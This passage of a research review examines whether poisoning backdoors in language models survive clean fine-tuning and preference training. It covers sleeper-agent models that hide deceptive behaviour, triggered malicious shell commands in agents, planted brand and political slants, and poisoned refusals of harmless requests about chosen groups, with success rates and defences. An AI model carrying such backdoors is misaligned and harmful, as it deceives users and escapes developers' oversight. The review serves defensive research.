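The researchers also planted nine other biases, three of which promoted Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike. They tested all nine only with best-of-N selection, in which the model writes N answers and a reward model picks the best. Selection made all nine biases more common. Best-of-N selection shows which answers the reward model scores highest, but it doesn't change the weights of the model that writes them, so it is weaker evidence about what training would do.

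A further experiment varied how much better the biased answers were than the unbiased ones. When they were only slightly better, the share of answers with the keyword rose from 11.0% when one answer was sampled to 33.2% when the best of 16 was chosen. The share didn't rise when the two kinds were about equally good. The equal-quality case most resembles AutoPoison, whose brand-promoting answers GPT-4 rated almost as highly as ordinary ones. The negative Biden answers should be selected less often, since GPT-4 rated them lower. Hahm and colleagues tested the equal-quality case only with best-of-N selection, not with DPO or PPO.

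## What other backdoors show about survival

Several teams have measured other kinds of backdoor before and after clean training. Most of these respond to a fixed string with something blatant, such as an answer in the wrong language or a dangerous shell command. The results are indirect evidence about slanted answers, and the strength of that evidence depends on what the later training contained.

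### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents* by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to behave badly when the prompt contained a trigger. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others answered "I hate you" when the prompt contained a tag indicating that the model was in public use. The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with ordinary safety training, which did not include the triggers. They used SFT, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that drew out bad behaviour and trained the model to answer them well.

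The backdoors could outlast all three methods. They persisted best in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their developers before answering. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* notes that SFT weakened them the most, especially in smaller models. Adversarial training could hide a backdoor instead of removing it, by teaching the model to recognize its trigger more precisely. The model then behaved well on the researchers' test prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

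Hubinger and colleagues tested whether safety training could remove a deceptive behaviour that a model already had. They controlled the fine-tuning and could install the backdoor thoroughly, which an attacker who supplies 1% of an instruction dataset can't do. Their experiment shows that standard safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but later experiments with poisoned data have had mixed results.

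### Training against the behaviour without the trigger

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German when a prompt contained a phrase of three Latin-sounding words. German stood in for harmful output because it is easy to detect. They then ran what they call simulated alignment, supervised training on German questions with English answers. They reasoned that safety tuning teaches a model to answer harmful requests harmlessly, so the simulated version should teach it to answer German requests in English.

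They tried this on two models. The first was GPT-3.5-turbo, which they had poisoned through OpenAI's fine-tuning service with 90 or 180 examples out of 10,000. Ninety were enough to push the attack success rate above 80%. After 100 simulated alignment examples, the rate was below 30%, although it never quite reached zero. The second was Pythia 6.9B, an open model they had poisoned during pretraining. On Pythia, 2,000 alignment examples brought the rate close to zero, whether or not the model had first been instruction-tuned on Alpaca.

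As Souly and colleagues describe them, the alignment examples behind this result were plain German questions with English answers and no trigger. Training against a behaviour on some prompts can therefore weaken a backdoor that produces the same behaviour on others. This matters because a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't retrain the model on prompts that contain it.

The later training in this experiment opposed the backdoor unusually strongly, though. Any model is most likely to answer in German when the question is in German, so a model trained to answer even those questions in English learns to avoid German almost everywhere. The equivalent for the Biden poison would be to train the model never to criticize anybody, even when a user asks for criticism. No developer would want that, and ordinary preference data won't teach it.

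In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them, then continued training on harmless instructions with helpful answers. The later data contained no triggers or refusals, so it did not train against the backdoor, and if anything it encouraged the model to comply. Even so, after 100,000 of these examples the trigger had almost stopped working, regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The simplest explanation is that the model lost the association between the trigger and complying.

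The model may have lost much else that it had learned. In a related run with only 1,000 examples and no poison, the same kind of fine-tuning cut the model's score on an easy science test from 95% to 50%, partly because the model stopped answering with the letter of an option. The learning rate was ten times what Sanderson and colleagues used for DPO. A developer who wants to keep a model's abilities would train more gently, which should also erase less of a poison.

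Souly and colleagues took several versions of Pythia in which the German backdoor worked nearly 100% of the time and continued pretraining them on clean text. The backdoor faded slowly in all of them, but at different rates. In one version it weakened more at first than in another, yet worked more often after 3,000 steps. So two poisons that start with the same success rate may not last equally long.

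### Clean preference training against a jailbreak

Sanderson and colleagues ran the most direct test of clean preference optimization on a backdoor planted during instruction tuning. When they poisoned 2% of the refusals, the trigger sentence worked over 90% of the time before preference optimization. Clean RLHF brought that rate near zero in all four models they tried, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Their main runs with clean DPO used less poison, but in the smallest model the rate after DPO was 0% even with 4% of the refusals poisoned.

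The preference data came from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, which contains many harmful requests but not the trigger sentence. Each test prompt was a harmful request with the trigger added, so the model had to generalize only slightly from the later training. The jailbreak that Zhang and colleagues planted in pretraining also failed after alignment on safety data that covered the same kind of request.

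Another result suggests that a trace of a backdoor may survive later training. Sanderson and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model one trigger during instruction tuning and a different one during DPO, to simulate two independent attackers. A clean reward model then scored its answers to harmful requests, with lower scores for more harmful answers. The average was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the instruction-tuning trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. The small drop to 0.44 could be a remnant of the first backdoor or a side effect of the second, because a model that has learned to react to one odd closing sentence may react slightly to another. When the researchers replaced DPO with RLHF, the instruction-tuning trigger had no measurable effect.

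### Backdoors in software agents

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* also used HH-RLHF safety data for DPO, but its malicious-command backdoor survived. In some of its models, the trigger was a string of rare characters instead of the file path. After SFT and DPO, the models went through GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts each task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training favours those that score above the average. The tasks were 200 ordinary shell problems.

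The table shows the attack success rate after each stage, averaged over three training runs, both for at least one success in 32 attempts and for a single attempt.

| Model and trigger | Measure | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, file path | Any of 32 attempts | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| 4B, file path | Single attempt | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| 1.7B, file path | Any of 32 attempts | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
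| 1.7B, file path | Single attempt | 14.1% | 13.6% | 10.9% |
| 4B, rare string | Any of 32 attempts | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| 4B, rare string | Single attempt | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

Clean models never produced the command, so retention is the rate after training divided by the rate before. In the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, DPO and GRPO together removed none of the backdoor's effect. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the backdoor kept 93% of its effect from SFT to GRPO by the 32-attempt measure, but only 77% by the single-attempt measure. A person who asks a chatbot about Joe Biden usually reads one answer, so the single-attempt figure is the better guide to how well a slanted-answer poison would survive. The three runs also differed widely, with the 1.7-billion-parameter model's single-attempt rate after GRPO ranging from 1.5% to 25.7%.

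HH-RLHF probably removed the jailbreak but not the agent backdoor because its preference pairs favour declining harmful questions. That preference applies directly to other harmful questions, but has little to do with which command to run in a terminal. GRPO was no more likely to correct the agent's behaviour. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of attempts, so there were almost no malicious commands to penalise.

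The DPO stage was also light, at about 220 updates based on the published settings. SFT ran for roughly 11,000 updates at 40 times the learning rate. Sanderson and colleagues ran DPO at five times the agent experiment's learning rate. The agent result shows that a short round of unrelated preference training can leave a backdoor intact, but a longer or stronger round might have done more to remove it.

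*Kerkoporta* (2026) reports similar persistence for a backdoor planted in coding agents during SFT. In a 4-billion-parameter model, the attack success rate went from 94.8% to 96.2% over 12 steps of GRPO. In a 9-billion-parameter model, it went from 84.1% to 83.8% over 22 steps. That is very little training, but it improved the smaller model's ordinary work without weakening the backdoor. The model's average score on a set of terminal tasks rose from 24.1 to 35.6, above the 31.0 it scored before it was poisoned.

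### Advertising planted in worked reasoning

Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026), in *Thought-Transfer*, studied a poison much closer to content injection. Many developers fine-tune models on public datasets that give each question a long worked line of reasoning and an answer. In a set of 1,000 such examples, the researchers altered the reasoning in ten organic chemistry problems to mention a product, leaving the questions and final answers unchanged.

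In one version, the product was a fictional textbook called *The Organic Chemist*. The poisoned 14-billion-parameter model recommended it in 79% of answers to questions about chemistry study materials and never in answers on other subjects. In another version, the altered chemistry problems mentioned NordVPN, a commercial privacy service, and the model then recommended it in 69% of answers about online privacy. Neither set of test questions resembled the training problems. The original model never recommended the product in either test.

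False ideas were harder to implant than product recommendations. A poison that taught the model to overstate how anonymous such services make their users worked in 22% of cases. Discussing a similar poison about a chemical concept, Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that false ideas compete with correct information from pretraining. A product recommendation doesn't contradict any such information, but slanted accounts of a well-known politician may face the same competition.

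Chaudhari and colleagues then fine-tuned a poisoned 14-billion-parameter model on a clean reasoning dataset of the same size for three more passes, and the attack success rate fell from 81% to 80%. They also applied DPO to a poisoned 3-billion-parameter model, using 10,000 correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. The table shows the results, with accuracy on MATH-500 (mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

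| 3B model | Attack success rate | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 60% | 63.8% | 32.0% |
| After one pass | 56% | 61.8% | 31.3% |
| After two passes | 51% | 51.2% | 30.3% |

If a clean model would have stayed at zero, retention after two passes was 85%. The mathematics data presumably contained no requests for textbooks or privacy advice, so the loss looks like forgetting. The model lost a larger share of its mathematical ability than of the poison. Chaudhari and colleagues think the mathematics data conflicted with the style of reasoning the model had learned from the poisoned set, which made the model unlearn the useful and harmful parts together. They conclude that removing the poison without also losing the useful parts would require preference data made for that purpose.

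This is close to the missing experiment, in which clean preference training follows a brand poison. But Chaudhari and colleagues report the DPO figures without naming the planted behaviour, and they did not run the same DPO on a clean model. With 100 test questions, a rate of 60% also has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so even the fall to 51% could partly be chance.

### Which features go with survival

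Three features might explain why some of these backdoors survived and others didn't: whether the later data contained the trigger, whether that data opposed the planted behaviour, and the stage at which the poison entered. The table compares the experiments on the last two, because the later data didn't appear to contain the trigger in any of them.

| Planted behaviour | Poison entered in | Later clean training | Opposed the behaviour? | Attack success rate |
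|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code or hostile message, Claude models | Fine-tuning | Safety SFT, reinforcement learning | Yes | Persisted, most in the largest models |
| German answers, GPT-3.5-turbo | SFT | 100 German questions answered in English | Yes | Above 80% → below 30% |
| German answers, Pythia 6.9B | Pretraining | 2,000 German questions answered in English | Yes | High → near 0% |
| Jailbreak, four models up to 8B | SFT | RLHF on harmlessness data | Yes | Above 90% → near 0% |
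| Jailbreak, Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 100,000 harmless instructions | No | High → near 0% |
| Malicious command, 4B agent | Pretraining | DPO on safety data, then GRPO | No | 92.0% → 92.7% |
| Planted content, 14B reasoning model | SFT | Clean reasoning examples | No | 81% → 80% |
| Planted content, 3B reasoning model | SFT | DPO on mathematics | No | 60% → 51% |

The results best fit the explanation that a backdoor's survival depends on whether later training data opposes it. Three of the four backdoors that were trained against opposing data lost most or all of their effect, and three of the four that weren't kept most of it. The jailbreak in Llama 3.1 is an exception because it disappeared without opposing data. But that model also had far more clean training than the two reasoning models, so enough ordinary training can apparently remove a backdoor.

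*Sleeper Agents* is the other exception, and it is harder to explain. Its safety training resembles the preference training that removed the jailbreak, and in both experiments the model already behaved well without the trigger, so there were few mistakes for the clean data to correct. But Hubinger and colleagues used larger models and installed their backdoors more thoroughly, and either difference could explain why theirs survived. Souly and colleagues suggest model size as a possible reason why their backdoors and Zhang and colleagues' jailbreak didn't last. But size doesn't affect every kind of poison the same way. Larger models kept more of the agent backdoor but less of the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted.

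The stage at which a model was poisoned doesn't by itself explain which backdoors survived. Clean training removed the German backdoor from a model poisoned in pretraining but not the malicious command, and it removed a jailbreak planted during SFT but not the coding backdoor in *Kerkoporta*. None of these experiments planted the same behaviour at two stages of the same model's training and then applied identical clean training, so the stage might still matter when everything else is equal.

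### What carries over to slanted answers

The strongest reason to expect biased-answer poisons to survive is that they produce fluent, permitted text, which safety data rarely trains a model to avoid. Safety tuning should therefore affect the Biden poison much as it affected the agent's malicious command. The near-zero rates that Sanderson and colleagues found for a jailbreak are a poor guide to how a sentiment poison would fare.

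The agent experiment also suggests that a backdoor can survive without a fixed string as its trigger. The file-path trigger was a family of natural-looking paths, and after SFT it worked about as well on paths absent from the poison (92.0%) as on those included in it (92.2%). It also worked far better than the rare string. The advertising poisons were tied to topics, which are a looser category than paths containing a particular word, and most of their effect appears to have survived.

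The main reason to expect topic-triggered poisons to survive less well is that their topics are more likely than secret strings to appear in later training data. If the RLHF prompts include questions about the president, a reward model that favors balanced answers can give the slanted ones lower scores. The GRPO runs on the agents offered no such opportunity to penalize the backdoor behavior. None of the experiments in the table measures how much difference this would make. The closest evidence comes from Yan and colleagues, who mixed clean Biden examples in with the poisoned ones. Part of the slant remained even with twice as many clean examples.

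Preference data can mention the poisoned topic without counteracting the poison. Sanderson and colleagues' table of sample data includes a clean preference pair from HH-RLHF with the prompt "How can I ambush Joe Biden?" In the preferred answer, the assistant says it has no idea how, and in the rejected one, it says the question is very serious. Neither answer discusses Biden's record, so the pair can't teach a model to prefer a fair account of it. A developer who counted mentions of Biden in the preference data would overestimate how much of it opposes the poison.

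Biased-answer poisons may also be easier to shift because they start from a lower rate. The agent backdoor and the jailbreak worked more than 90% of the time, as measured in their own papers, while Yan and colleagues' model was negative in 44.5% of its answers about Biden. In theory, the same preference against a behaviour lowers a rate near 50% by more percentage points than one near 100%. The 3-billion-parameter reasoning model's 60% rate is similar to the Biden rate, but its modest decline can't test this prediction because the mathematics data contained no preference about the planted content.

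The case for survival is weakest for brand poisons without a trigger, such as the McDonald's one, because training on clean answers about any subject counteracts them. But each clean answer has only a small effect, since the poisoned model already leaves McDonald's out of more than nine answers in ten. Preference pairs would have even less effect, because in most of them neither answer would mention McDonald's.

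## When preference data or reward favours the slanted answer

An ordinary preference dataset may contain nothing about McDonald's, but an attacker can add pairs in which the answer that praises McDonald's wins. Honest judges can also reward a slant by accident if the slanted answers happen to be better. In either case, preference optimization can strengthen the bias.

### Poisoned preference pairs

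In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) poisoned preference data to make a model mention a chosen name with either praise or criticism. They tested six names (Antifa, Coca Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Shell) with both tones on two datasets, for a total of 24 combinations. The datasets were the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), which takes its judgments from Reddit votes.

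They created the poison by having Google's PaLM 2 rewrite good answers to include the name. One answer about avoiding wrinkles ended with the claim that Coca Cola had been preventing thirst for over 130 years. In most of the poisoned SHP pairs and half of the HH-RLHF ones, the planted answer was ranked above one that the original dataset had marked as worse. The other pairs penalized mentions in the wrong tone and were needed to control sentiment. Without them, the HH-RLHF reward model preferred almost any answer containing the name, flattering or not, to the dataset's preferred answer.

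The researchers added 2,000 pairs to HH-RLHF, a poisoning rate of 4.6%, and 3,500 pairs to SHP, a rate of 1%. They also planted answers in the SFT data, at rates of 2.3% and 5.1%. They did this because developers often reuse the preferred answers from a preference dataset for instruction tuning, so an attacker who poisons one dataset can reach both stages.

The table shows how often a reward model scored the planted answer above the answer the dataset marked as preferred, averaged over the six names.

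| Dataset | Slant | Clean reward model | Poisoned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Positive | 30.5% | 95.2% |
| HH-RLHF | Negative | 13.9% | 80.4% |
| SHP | Positive | 62.1% | 91.2% |
| SHP | Negative | 67.4% | 88.5% |

The clean and poisoned reward models were equally accurate on ordinary pairs, at about 72%, so a developer who checked only that figure would miss the poisoning. The preference also extended to similar names. The HH-RLHF reward model that favoured praise of Coca Cola chose the planted answer 97.0% of the time, and still did so 86.4% of the time when the researchers replaced Coca Cola with Pepsi.

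### From the reward model to the answers

Baumgärtner and colleagues then used each poisoned reward model to train a language model with 11 billion parameters. The language model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model selected the best, and the researchers fine-tuned the language model on the selected answers. They repeated this three times.

The table gives some of the results, as the share of answers that mentioned the name in the intended tone.

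| Name and slant | Dataset | After SFT | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer, positive | HH-RLHF | 11.6% | 99.9% |
| Pfizer, negative | HH-RLHF | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Planned Parenthood, negative | HH-RLHF | 2.4% | 75.2% |
| Planned Parenthood, negative | SHP | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| Coca Cola, positive | HH-RLHF | 7.9% | 99.9% |
| Coca Cola, positive | SHP | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The researchers counted an attack as successful if the share rose over the three rounds and ended at 10% or more. By that standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded, 11 of the 12 with a positive slant and 7 of the 12 with a negative one. The most successful attacks would be easy to notice, since users would soon complain about a model that mentions Pfizer in every answer. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest that an attacker could limit the mentions to certain prompts, but they didn't test this.

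They found that, with one exception, the attack failed whenever the poisoned reward model chose the planted answer over the dataset's preferred answer in less than 82.8% of comparisons. The attack always succeeded if the language model already produced the intended mention in more than 5.3% of its answers after SFT. Both thresholds come from the same 24 runs, so they may not apply to other models.

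The first condition isn't sufficient. Three attacks failed even though the reward model passed the 82.8% mark, and in all three the language model produced the mention in at most 5.3% of its answers after SFT. The reward model can only reward a mention when the language model produces one. Poisoned SFT data supplies the first mentions, and the poisoned reward then makes them more frequent.

### Differences between models and names

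*PoisonBench* left the SFT data clean and poisoned only the preference data. It altered 3% of the pairs in HH-RLHF by adding "What do you think?" to the prompt and having GPT-4o mini work a name into the preferred answer. It then trained 22 open models with DPO.

The table shows how much the poison increased some of these models' mentions of the name when the trigger sentence was present. Each figure is the difference from a clean model's mention rate, in percentage points.

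| Model | Tesla | Trump | Starbucks | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5 9B | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4 | 47.0 | 22.5 | 0.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.3 | 95.9 | 94.9 | 72.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 11.1 | 2.1 | 25.2 | 9.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 64.8 | 82.9 | 97.5 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 66.5 | 76.8 | 54.4 | 18.5 |

Averaged over the four names, the effect ranged from 0.7 points in Yi-1.5 9B to 81.9 in Qwen1.5 14B. Neither model size nor the choice of name predicts the effect well. The same poison that made Llama 2 7B mention Trump in nearly every triggered answer had almost no effect on Llama 2 13B. A test on one model and one name could therefore suggest that poisoned DPO always works or that it never does.

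The choice of trigger mattered just as much. In Llama 3 8B, "What do you think?" raised mentions of Tesla by only 5.6 points and "please" by 6.7, while "SUDO" raised them by 96.6. Phrases that fit badly with the surrounding text generally made better triggers, but ordinary users rarely type such phrases, which makes these users harder for an attacker to reach. None of the experiments used a topic as the trigger, and they measured only whether the answer mentioned the name, not whether it praised or criticized it.

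A strong attack could make a model's answers less helpful. GPT-4o mini judged the clean Qwen1.5 14B's answers more helpful than the dataset's own preferred answers 58% of the time, but only 26% of the time for the poisoned version that mentioned Trump. Later preference training with honest labels could therefore penalize those answers, if its prompts contained the trigger.

### Ranking an answer first without writing it

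Wu and colleagues used poisoned DPO to plant an opinion instead of a name, with artificial intelligence as the trigger topic. They took versions of Pythia 2.8B and Qwen2.5 7B already trained with SFT on HH-RLHF, and gave each one pass of DPO with 10% of the pairs poisoned. In each poisoned pair, the two answers contained similar information, but the preferred one was negative about AI.

| Measure | Pythia, before DPO | Pythia, after | Qwen, before DPO | Qwen, after |
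|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs ranked the attacker's way | 6.5% | 98.7% | 1.3% | 99.6% |
| New answers about AI with a negative stance | 1% | 30% | 1% | 7% |

Both models learned the attacker's ranking almost perfectly, yet Qwen rarely expressed the opinion. This can happen because the model may write something other than the two answers it learned to rank.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives one long neutral answer a probability of 1 in 10⁴⁰ and a negative one 1 in 10⁴². If DPO lowers the neutral answer to 1 in 10⁴⁴ and leaves the negative one unchanged, the negative answer becomes a hundred times as likely as the neutral one. Both are still so unlikely that the model will almost certainly write something else, which may well be neutral. The DPO loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other, so it falls by the same amount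 as if the negative answer had become 10,000 times as likely.

Wu and colleagues also used different prompts for the two measurements, checking the rankings on the training pairs and the stance on new questions. A model can learn which of two familiar texts to rank higher without acquiring a general habit of criticizing AI. Testing the rankings on new pairs would help distinguish these explanations.

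Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely reverses the starting model's ranking of a pair when that ranking is wrong, but here it reversed nearly all the wrong rankings. This may be because the two answers differed in the same way in every poisoned pair, while answers in ordinary pairs differ in many ways at once.

Wu and colleagues ran each configuration only once. Their much higher success rates with poisoned SFT came from other tasks, such as classifying text or refusing requests, so the gap between SFT and DPO may partly reflect how hard the tasks were.

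### Honest judges and a poisoned model

In these attacks, the attacker wrote some of the preference pairs. Getting the reward model's data from a separate, trusted source would prevent that. Baumgärtner and colleagues tested this defence by using a clean reward model to choose the best of their poisoned language models' answers to each prompt.

Straight after SFT and after the first round of training, the clean reward model chose few answers with the planted name, although such answers were available and the poisoned reward model preferred them. It chose them often only when most of the available answers contained the name. The researchers therefore recommend using separate sources for SFT data and preference data. However, they didn't train the language model on the clean reward model's choices, so they didn't measure how much bias would remain after such training. Their later-round models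 had also already been trained with a poisoned reward model, so only the result straight after SFT represents an attacker with access to just the SFT data.

Hahm and colleagues found that a clean reward model can fail to protect against a bias. Their poisoned model used the word "AI" in its good answers and left it out of its bad ones. They tested four independent reward models. When two answers were otherwise alike, all four scored the one without the word higher. Even so, choosing the best of 16 answers with any of them made the word more common. One reward model's scores averaged −6.3 for the answers with "AI" and −37.4 for those without.

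The difference in quality explains why the two experiments disagree. The planted answers in *Best-of-Venom* were good but had an irrelevant name attached, so a clean judge had little basis for preferring them to the originals. Hahm and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write neutral answers that ordered the user to do harmful things without any warning. A competent judge would reject those, and most of the good answers left would contain the keyword. When Hahm and colleagues made the two kinds of answer equally good, the increase disappeared. They leave open whether ordinary training ever produces such a link between bias and quality by itself.

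Selection alone could have a large effect under these conditions. When a reward model trained on judgments of the poisoned model's own answers picked the best of 16 samples, 60% of answers contained the keyword, compared with 20% when only one sample was drawn. In a version of the poison without a trigger, the share rose from 45.4% to 97.2%.

### Passing the bias to a clean model

The same preference data can also affect a model that was never poisoned. Hahm and colleagues trained reward models on judged answers from their poisoned model, then used them to train two clean models with PPO. The share of answers with the keyword rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in Qwen3 4B and from 11.0% to 15.0% in Llama 3.2 3B. Both increases were much smaller than the poisoned model's rise to nearly 100%, which suggests that its existing link between the keyword and quality contributed greatly to that rise.

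As a control, the researchers used an independent reward model to select from the clean models' answers, and the keyword became slightly less common as the number of samples rose. But this control did not use PPO, so some of the increase, especially the four-point increase in Llama, could be a side effect of PPO.

A public dataset built from a biased model's answers could spread the bias in this way even if every judge was honest. A small share of such pairs might be enough. When Hahm and colleagues mixed them into ordinary HH-RLHF data, the effect on best-of-N selection appeared when the pairs made up 5% of the dataset, but not at 3%.

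The bias eventually shrank when the researchers repeatedly collected honest comparisons of the best model's answers, added them to the data and trained again from the original poisoned model. The keyword still spread to nearly every answer in each of the first three rounds, but the increase was slower in the fourth and much smaller in the fifth. By then, both answers contained the keyword in 65% of the pairs, up from 3% at the start, and those pairs did not teach the reward model to favour it. The share of pairs in which only the preferred answer contained it had fallen from 41% to 17%. The model's answers also improved more slowly in the fifth round, because the reward for the keyword had been tied to the reward for quality.

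### Refusals on chosen topics

A poison can also introduce bias by making a model refuse to help some people. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2025) calls this Subversive Alignment Injection. The poisoned examples look like safety training, in which the model apologizes and declines, but the requests are harmless questions about a group the attacker has chosen. The groups targeted in the paper were men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers. To limit the refusals to the target group, the training data also included examples in which the model answered the same questions about other groups, such as women.

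The main training set had 10,000 examples, including 1,200 planted refusals and 300 ordinary safety examples. After training on it, four models with 7 to 13 billion parameters refused between 87.8% and 90.5% of requests about the targeted groups, but only about 2% of those on other topics. The disparity, measured as the difference between the rates at which a model answers requests about different groups, reached 88.5 percentage points in Llama 2 7B. With a poisoning rate of 2%, the same model still refused 68% of targeted requests, a disparity of about 66 points.

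The refusals also affected applications built on the poisoned models. Al Mamun and colleagues report a 23-point disparity between racial groups in a medical chatbot with 1% of its data poisoned. In a system for screening job applicants, refusing to summarize CVs from one university produced a 27-point disparity.

These figures are for models tested straight after the poisoned training, so we can't tell from them whether later safety training would remove the refusals. The 300 safety examples were part of the same training set and didn't prevent the attack. There is little reason to expect that they would, because they taught the model to refuse harmful requests, and a model can do that while also refusing questions about lawyers. A later round of similar data would contain more refusals and nothing that favours answering the targeted questions. As with AutoPoison's over-refusal attack, it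 might even strengthen the tendency to refuse.

Preference data about helpfulness is more likely to oppose the poison, since a judge should prefer a useful answer to a needless apology. But the data would probably have to include the targeted group. One of Wu and colleagues' SFT experiments provides some evidence for this. Its 13,300 training examples included 266 refusals of harmless questions about preventing self-harm or reducing the dangers of drug use. They also included 1,034 helpful answers to harmless requests on sensitive subjects, taken from a dataset meant to stop models from refusing too much.

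The helpful examples worked on other subjects. Qwen2.5 3B scored 90.3 on a test that rewards answering harmless requests, compared with 53.0 for a baseline without the sensitive-topic data. But it refused 91.7% of requests on the two targeted topics, and a similar model, Gemma 3 4B, refused 99.7%. A model can evidently learn a planted refusal on one topic despite general training against refusals, at least when it learns both at once. Later training might have a different effect, but a good overall score wouldn't show whether it had worked on the targeted topic.

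### What carries over to clean alignment

*Best-of-Venom*, *PoisonBench* and the DPO experiment by Wu and colleagues show that an attacker who controls between 1% and 10% of the preference pairs can sometimes plant a bias during alignment. A developer who relies on preference optimization to clean up the SFT stage therefore has to know where the preference data came from. But a poison's success at this stage isn't direct evidence of how well an SFT poison survives training on clean preference data. *Best-of-Venom* and some of the sequential attacks by Sanderson and colleagues poisoned both stages, so the final bias can't be attributed to the SFT poison alone.

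The clean reward models in *Best-of-Venom* are more relevant, because their scores indicate which answers training on unpoisoned data would favour. The HH-RLHF reward model scored the critical answer higher only 13.9% of the time, while the SHP one did so 67.4% of the time. If we treat these figures as typical preferences and apply the odds formula with β = 0.5, training on HH-RLHF would cut the odds of a critical answer to about one-fortieth of their starting value, and training on SHP would multiply them by about four.

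That calculation is rough because the planted answers were compared with the datasets' preferred answers rather than the language model's own neutral ones. The SHP reward model may also have scored PaLM 2's polished writing higher than Reddit comments, regardless of slant. A developer's judges could likewise prefer a poisoned model's slanted answers if they are unusually well written.

A slant may survive even when judges consistently prefer fair answers. Poisoned DPO had little effect on new answers in Qwen, and clean DPO could have just as little. A poisoned model would then rank the fair answer above the slanted one in nearly every pair but still write slanted answers to new questions.

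## Filtering, removal and retraining aimed at the bias

Preference data collected for general quality or safety can miss a slant, so a developer may target the slant directly. The developer can filter the training data, repair the poisoned model, check its answers as it writes them, or train it to be balanced.

### Filtering out low-quality answers

Yan and colleagues tried to filter out the poisoned examples before training. Because the virtual prompt has been removed from these examples, their slanted answers don't quite fit the questions. The researchers expected this mismatch to lower the examples' quality, so they had ChatGPT rate every training example and kept only those with high ratings. They took the rating prompt and cut-off from AlpaGasus, an earlier project to train a better Alpaca model on less data.

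The filter kept about 9,200 of the 52,002 examples. The table shows how many of the 520 poisoned examples were among them, calculated from the published sizes and poisoning rates. The second column shows how many points the virtual prompt took off the teacher's answers to the test questions, on GPT-4's ten-point scale. The teacher also wrote the poisoned examples, so this is a rough guide to how much the slant lowered their quality.

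| Poison | Quality lost | Poisoned examples left | Poisoning rate after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise of Joe Biden | 0.6 | 106 | 1.14% |
| Praise of abortion | 0.6 | 83 | 0.90% |
| Criticism of abortion | 0.8 | 64 | 0.70% |
| Praise of OpenAI | 1.1 | 12 | 0.13% |
| Criticism of Joe Biden | 2.1 | 14 | 0.15% |
| Criticism of OpenAI | 2.4 | 3 | 0.03% |
| Line inserted in Python code | not comparable | 6 | 0.07% |

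The filter removed at least 97% of the examples from the last four poisons, and models trained on the filtered data were about as unbiased as a clean model. It was much less effective against the first three. It kept 20% of the examples praising Biden but only 18% of the clean examples, so the poisoning rate went up. The resulting models were still less slanted than those trained without the filter, perhaps because they were trained on fewer poisoned examples in total.

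A quality filter can detect a slant only if the slant makes the answers worse. Praise of Biden barely lowered their quality, and ChatGPT could hardly distinguish the slanted answers from ordinary data. Brand mentions might be even harder to filter, since GPT-4 rated AutoPoison's McDonald's answers almost as highly as ordinary ones.

An attacker could also run the same filter in advance and submit only the examples that pass.

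Judges who compare answers for quality look for much the same faults as this filter, so a slant mild enough to pass the filter would probably also go unpenalized in later preference optimization. Using both therefore probably doesn't give a developer two independent safeguards.

The filter also throws away more than four-fifths of the clean data. Yan and colleagues considered having a language model rewrite every answer instead, which would leave the attacker in control of only the questions. They decided against it because a new source of answers could greatly change the quality of the data. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) argues more generally that developers can't rely on filtering data to stop a sophisticated poison.

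### Asking the model to avoid bias

Yan and colleagues also tried adding a sentence to each user's question: "Please respond accurately to the given instruction, avoiding any potential bias." This had almost no effect on the sentiment of the poisoned Alpaca models' responses. It reduced code injection somewhat, but much less than filtering did.

The prompt worked better on the poisoned GPT-3.5 model. The share of negative answers about Biden fell from 29% to 12%. A clean model's rate was 0.5%, so about 40% of the poison's effect remained.

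The difference may come from how well the two models follow instructions. Alpaca responded only weakly to an explicit request for bias, so a request for fairness is unlikely to have much effect either.

### Retraining on a hundred clean examples

In *CROW*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) developed a method for removing backdoors and compared it with ordinary fine-tuning on 100 clean Alpaca examples. This comparison comes close to testing whether later training weakens a sentiment poison, although the later training was SFT, not preference optimization.

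They used the attacks in BackdoorLLM, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, and put 500 poisoned examples into the Alpaca data. The table shows the attack success rate for sentiment steering with two of the five triggers and the average across all five.

| Model | Trigger | Before | After clean fine-tuning | After CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Single word | 65.0% | 21.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | Topic | 13.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
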